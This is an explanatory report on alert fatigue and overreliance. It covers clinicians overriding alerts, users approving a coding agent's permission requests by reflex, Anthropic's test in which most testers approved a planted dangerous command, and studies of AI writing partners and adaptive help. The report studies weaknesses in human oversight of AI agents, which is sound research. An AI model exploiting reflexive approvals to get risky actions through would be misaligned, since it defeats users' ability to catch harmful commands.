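|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden, of 1,000 | 927 | 927 |
| Relevant alerts overridden, of 73 | 0 | about 68 |
| Irrelevant alerts acted on, of 927 | 0 | about 68 |

Both doctors override 93% of alerts, about the same rate as the doctors in Medina. The override rate therefore can't show whether doctors are ignoring good warnings or correctly rejecting bad ones.

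### More alerts and repeated alerts

Hospital researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for clinicians' declining response to alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much work, or too many uninformative alerts to sort through, to consider each alert properly. An overloaded doctor might ignore even a new alert on a busy day. The other is desensitisation to repeated alerts, or habituation, which would lead a doctor to ignore a familiar alert even on a quiet day.

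If clinicians are overloaded, fewer alerts or a lighter workload should help, but if they are desensitised, a hospital should mainly remove alerts that keep repeating for the same drug or patient.

Override rates alone rarely show whether users override alerts because there is too much to read or because the alerts are repetitive. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a study by Slight and colleagues in UK hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. More alerts mean both more reading and more repetition, so either could explain this. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, in which case the alerts might not be responsible.

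The review's proposed remedies include software that learns how each clinician responds to alerts and suppresses some accordingly. Like the analyst's check panel, this software could learn from bad habits and stop showing a clinician relevant alerts that she has been dismissing.

The timing of alerts also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they had opened the chart for a specific purpose and the alert concerned something else. The same clinician thought doctors would welcome a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, and complained of needing six clicks to find one answer when no alert supplied it. This clinician evidently wanted relevant interruptions and disliked searching for information.

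Complaints are also an unreliable measure of how well alerts work. Some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that counted complaints might conclude that these alerts were causing no trouble, even though its staff were ignoring them.

### Permission requests from a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it stops to ask for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two articles may count different users or requests, so the increase isn't good evidence that people have become less careful.

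Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks an approval rate this high means many users approve by reflex. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted. Researchers could plant errors in some plans, as Ghosh and colleagues did, to see whether users reject the faulty ones.

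Users who reject 3% of requests can be catching at most 3 bad ones in every 100. If 5 in 100 are bad, they must be approving at least 2 of those, so overreliance is at least 40%. But if 1 in 100 is bad, they could be catching every bad request or none. A high approval rate is therefore proof of missed errors only when bad requests are more common than rejections.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that run without a permission request. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. If the least attentive users turn the requests off, the approval rate among the remaining users could fall, and scrutiny would appear to have improved even though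 more commands were running unchecked.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people would notice a bad request. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the researchers were studying their approvals.

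Only 143 users (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, an overreliance rate of about 86%. Users rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like habituation, but the testers may instead have been tired after a long session. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for instance because they worked faster and read less. Randomly assigning the dangerous command to an early or late position would deal with the second problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

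It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so the decline is hard to interpret. If they rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, the same rate at which ordinary users reject requests, then d', the measure of how well people tell good from bad, fell from about 0.93 early in a session to 0.24 later. That would mean the testers became much worse at recognising danger. But if their rejections of safe commands fell from 3% to 0.5%, d' stayed at about 0.93, which would mean they could recognise danger as well as before but had become less willing to reject anything.

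People working on their own projects might be more careful, since a destructive command could delete their work, or less careful, because nobody is evaluating them and they have been clicking "approve" for months. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an optional mode in March in which software decides which actions to allow. On 14 August, this mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, because an agent that rarely stops can do more work, so independent replication of the test would be valuable.

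In an earlier article, Anthropic wrote that asking for approval "keeps users safe" but also leads people to stop paying close attention. In the company's later test, the requests stopped about one dangerous command in seven. That is better than no protection, but far less than users might assume from a system that asks permission for everything.

In auto mode, when the software blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. It returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users therefore see far fewer approval requests, and a larger share of those requests should concern something risky. Both explanations of why people accept errors suggest that users would read these requests more carefully, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether they do.

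### Checks that wait to be asked for

People seem to make little use of help they have to request. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on online surveys, where often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications of the questions. Many respondents had already misunderstood the question by the time a system responded. Clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial also seldom acted on the warning behind an icon.

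Knowledge workers describe checking AI answers against other sources more often than opening the sources an AI cites. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people for examples of critical thinking when they used AI at work. Of these, 114 mentioned comparing an answer with an outside source, such as an official manual or a web search, but only 23 mentioned checking the references in the answer. These counts include only what people chose to write about, so the real numbers could be higher. Many AI answers may also have had no references to check.

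The players in the chess trial used their help button more each week, but that button revealed the best move, which saved them effort immediately. Checking an AI's answer takes extra effort and, if the AI is usually right, usually finds no errors. A company whose employees press "summarise" all day therefore shouldn't expect them to press "check this summary" nearly as often.

Low use of a check isn't always a failure. If an AI system is wrong 5% of the time and people check 5% of its outputs, they could in principle be checking the right ones. Researchers could tell only if the records of button presses also included which outputs were wrong.

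### A week with proactive writing partners

Some newer assistants offer comments without being asked. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) built an editor with AI "partners" that comment on a draft as the user writes. Sixteen employees of a large software company, all of whom had used AI writing tools before, used the editor for a week on writing of their own choice.

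Each user decided what the partners should do and when. For example, one user wanted a partner to challenge the ethics of an idea, and another wanted one to supply a character's inner thoughts. A partner could appear after a pause in typing, at the end of a sentence or when the user selected text, if a language model judged that the situation matched the user's instructions. It appeared as a small tag beside the draft, which faded after 15 seconds unless the user clicked it. Clicking opened a suggestion, usually a question, and users could then ask the partner to write or revise the text.

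Over 66 writing sessions, the partners offered 1,100 suggestions, or about one a minute. Users opened 42% of them.

| When the suggestion appeared | Suggestions | Ignored | Opened only | Opened, then asked the AI to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| At the end of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| After the user selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Suggestions did best after users selected text. Selecting text often means the user is already thinking about changing the passage, though it isn't quite a request for help. A pause is harder to interpret, because a writer who stops typing may be stuck or working out the next sentence. Since people chose which moments to use for each partner, the table doesn't show how the same suggestion would have done at a different moment.

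Ignoring a suggestion didn't necessarily mean people disliked it. They rated the partners' helpfulness at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and several liked being able to keep typing until the tag disappeared. They opened 42% of suggestions, but one week with about four 17-minute sessions is too short to show whether that rate would hold after several months.

Some suggestions did prompt people to examine their own work. One participant realised they had been arguing only one side of an issue, and others noticed gaps or saw that they had drifted from their goal. But questions didn't help when people lacked the knowledge to answer them. One participant said, "you actually have to tell me what I missed." Nadia, who didn't know that the loan limit had changed, would have the same difficulty.

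The partners mostly commented on the user's own draft, not on text from an AI system, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught errors. When people asked a partner to write something, they kept the result 84% of the time (206 of 244). Like the approval rate for coding agents, this rate could be high because the text was good or because people kept it without reading closely. Some participants worried about this, and one thought a permanent "help me write" button would tempt people to click it every time.

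### Offering help when people struggle

Liu and colleagues tried to detect when someone needed help. In their laboratory study, 32 people answered multiple-choice general-knowledge questions while the system tracked their mouse movements and the electrical conductance of their skin, which changes with mental strain. When its estimate of strain passed a threshold, the system displayed a box offering help. If they accepted, they selected a word or phrase from the question and a language model explained it.

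Each participant answered 20 questions with each of three versions of the system. The adaptive version changed its threshold for offering help after every question. It lowered the threshold if someone had answered incorrectly without an offer of help, so that the next offer would come sooner, and raised it if they had refused help. The inverted version did the opposite, and the third changed the threshold at random. The same model generated the explanations in all three versions.

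| Average per person | Adaptive | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of help in 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Acceptance rate | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |

Accuracy was 62% with the adaptive version, about 7 or 10 percentage points higher than with the other two versions, or one to two questions in 20. The improvement of 21% in the abstract is a less fair comparison because its baseline is a calibration round that everyone did first (41%).

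Better timing may not fully explain that benefit. People also accepted three or four more explanations with the adaptive version than with the other versions, and the extra help could account for the extra correct answers. The rules also partly determined the acceptance rates. The inverted version made more offers to people who had just refused one, so it isn't surprising that they refused again.

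The adaptive version would also be hard to use for checking AI outputs at work. It required the person's answer to be marked correct or incorrect after each question, which is easy with a quiz but not with a summary of a long report.

In interviews afterwards, 27 people said their confidence affected whether they accepted help. Some refused only when they were sure of the answer, but one accepted help even when completely certain, reasoning that there was no harm in being surer. That person treated an interruption as an invitation to rely on the AI rather than a reason to scrutinise it. Liu and colleagues didn't plant any wrong explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether people who readily accepted help would have noticed bad advice.

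### What 319 knowledge workers reported

Usage records leave out people's reasons, but surveys can collect them. Lee and colleagues recruited people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, asked each for three recent examples, and analyzed 936 examples in total. For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output. Participants also compared the effort the task took with and without AI.

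People reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression), so a 60% chance would fall to about 43% if nothing else changed. People with more confidence in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, were more likely to report critical thinking, but this association was smaller. General trust in AI had no clear association once the researchers had accounted for confidence in the particular task.

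Critical thinking is broader than scrutiny. Respondents counted setting goals, improving their prompts and adjusting the tone of a draft as critical thinking, though none of these involves looking for errors. The survey also began with examples of critical thinking, such as checking whether code was accurate, which may have encouraged respondents to report having done it.

The survey respondents' reasons for not thinking critically support both accounts of why people accept AI errors. Someone who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said "I just never thought about it", which fits the idea that people accept errors out of habit. A sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much time to consider the results, which fits the idea that people choose to accept them. 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 mentioned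 a lack of time. Others already had a sensible arrangement, including one person who wrote marketing text with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team.

### What self-reports can't show

Nobody scored the AI outputs in these 936 examples, so the survey can't show whether people who reported less critical thinking accepted more errors. They may have been most confident in the AI on easy tasks, where it is nearly always right and checking less does little harm.

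The association could also arise because people who rarely check stay confident, as in Biswas's simulation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causation, so it doesn't show that lowering people's confidence in AI would make them check more, or that using AI has weakened anyone's ability to think.

Self-reports of effort are just as hard to interpret. Respondents said AI had reduced the effort of evaluating and quality-checking in 55% of the examples where they rated it, and had increased it in 16%. The reductions could mean that AI helped people check or that they checked less. The researchers noticed that some respondents confused using less effort overall with putting less effort into critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the result. The sample was also young, with 72% of respondents under 35.

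Researchers could avoid some of these problems by combining a short survey with usage records. Suppose the policy analyst's employer planted a known error in one summary a week and recorded whether staff opened the source page. If it also asked staff how confident they were in each summary, it could see whether confident staff missed more errors or just spent less time checking correct summaries.

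Lee and colleagues recommend that AI tools interrupt people when they are likely to overlook the need for critical thinking, and also offer help on request. The survey didn't test either approach, but the respondents' reasons suggest where each might work. An interruption might help someone who never thought about checking and so would be unlikely to ask for help. The sales representative probably needs a faster check or a less demanding quota. Another 58 people found AI responses hard to inspect, in some cases because they didn't know the subject well enough. Even if a warning convinced them that an answer might be wrong, they could still be unable to tell whether it was.
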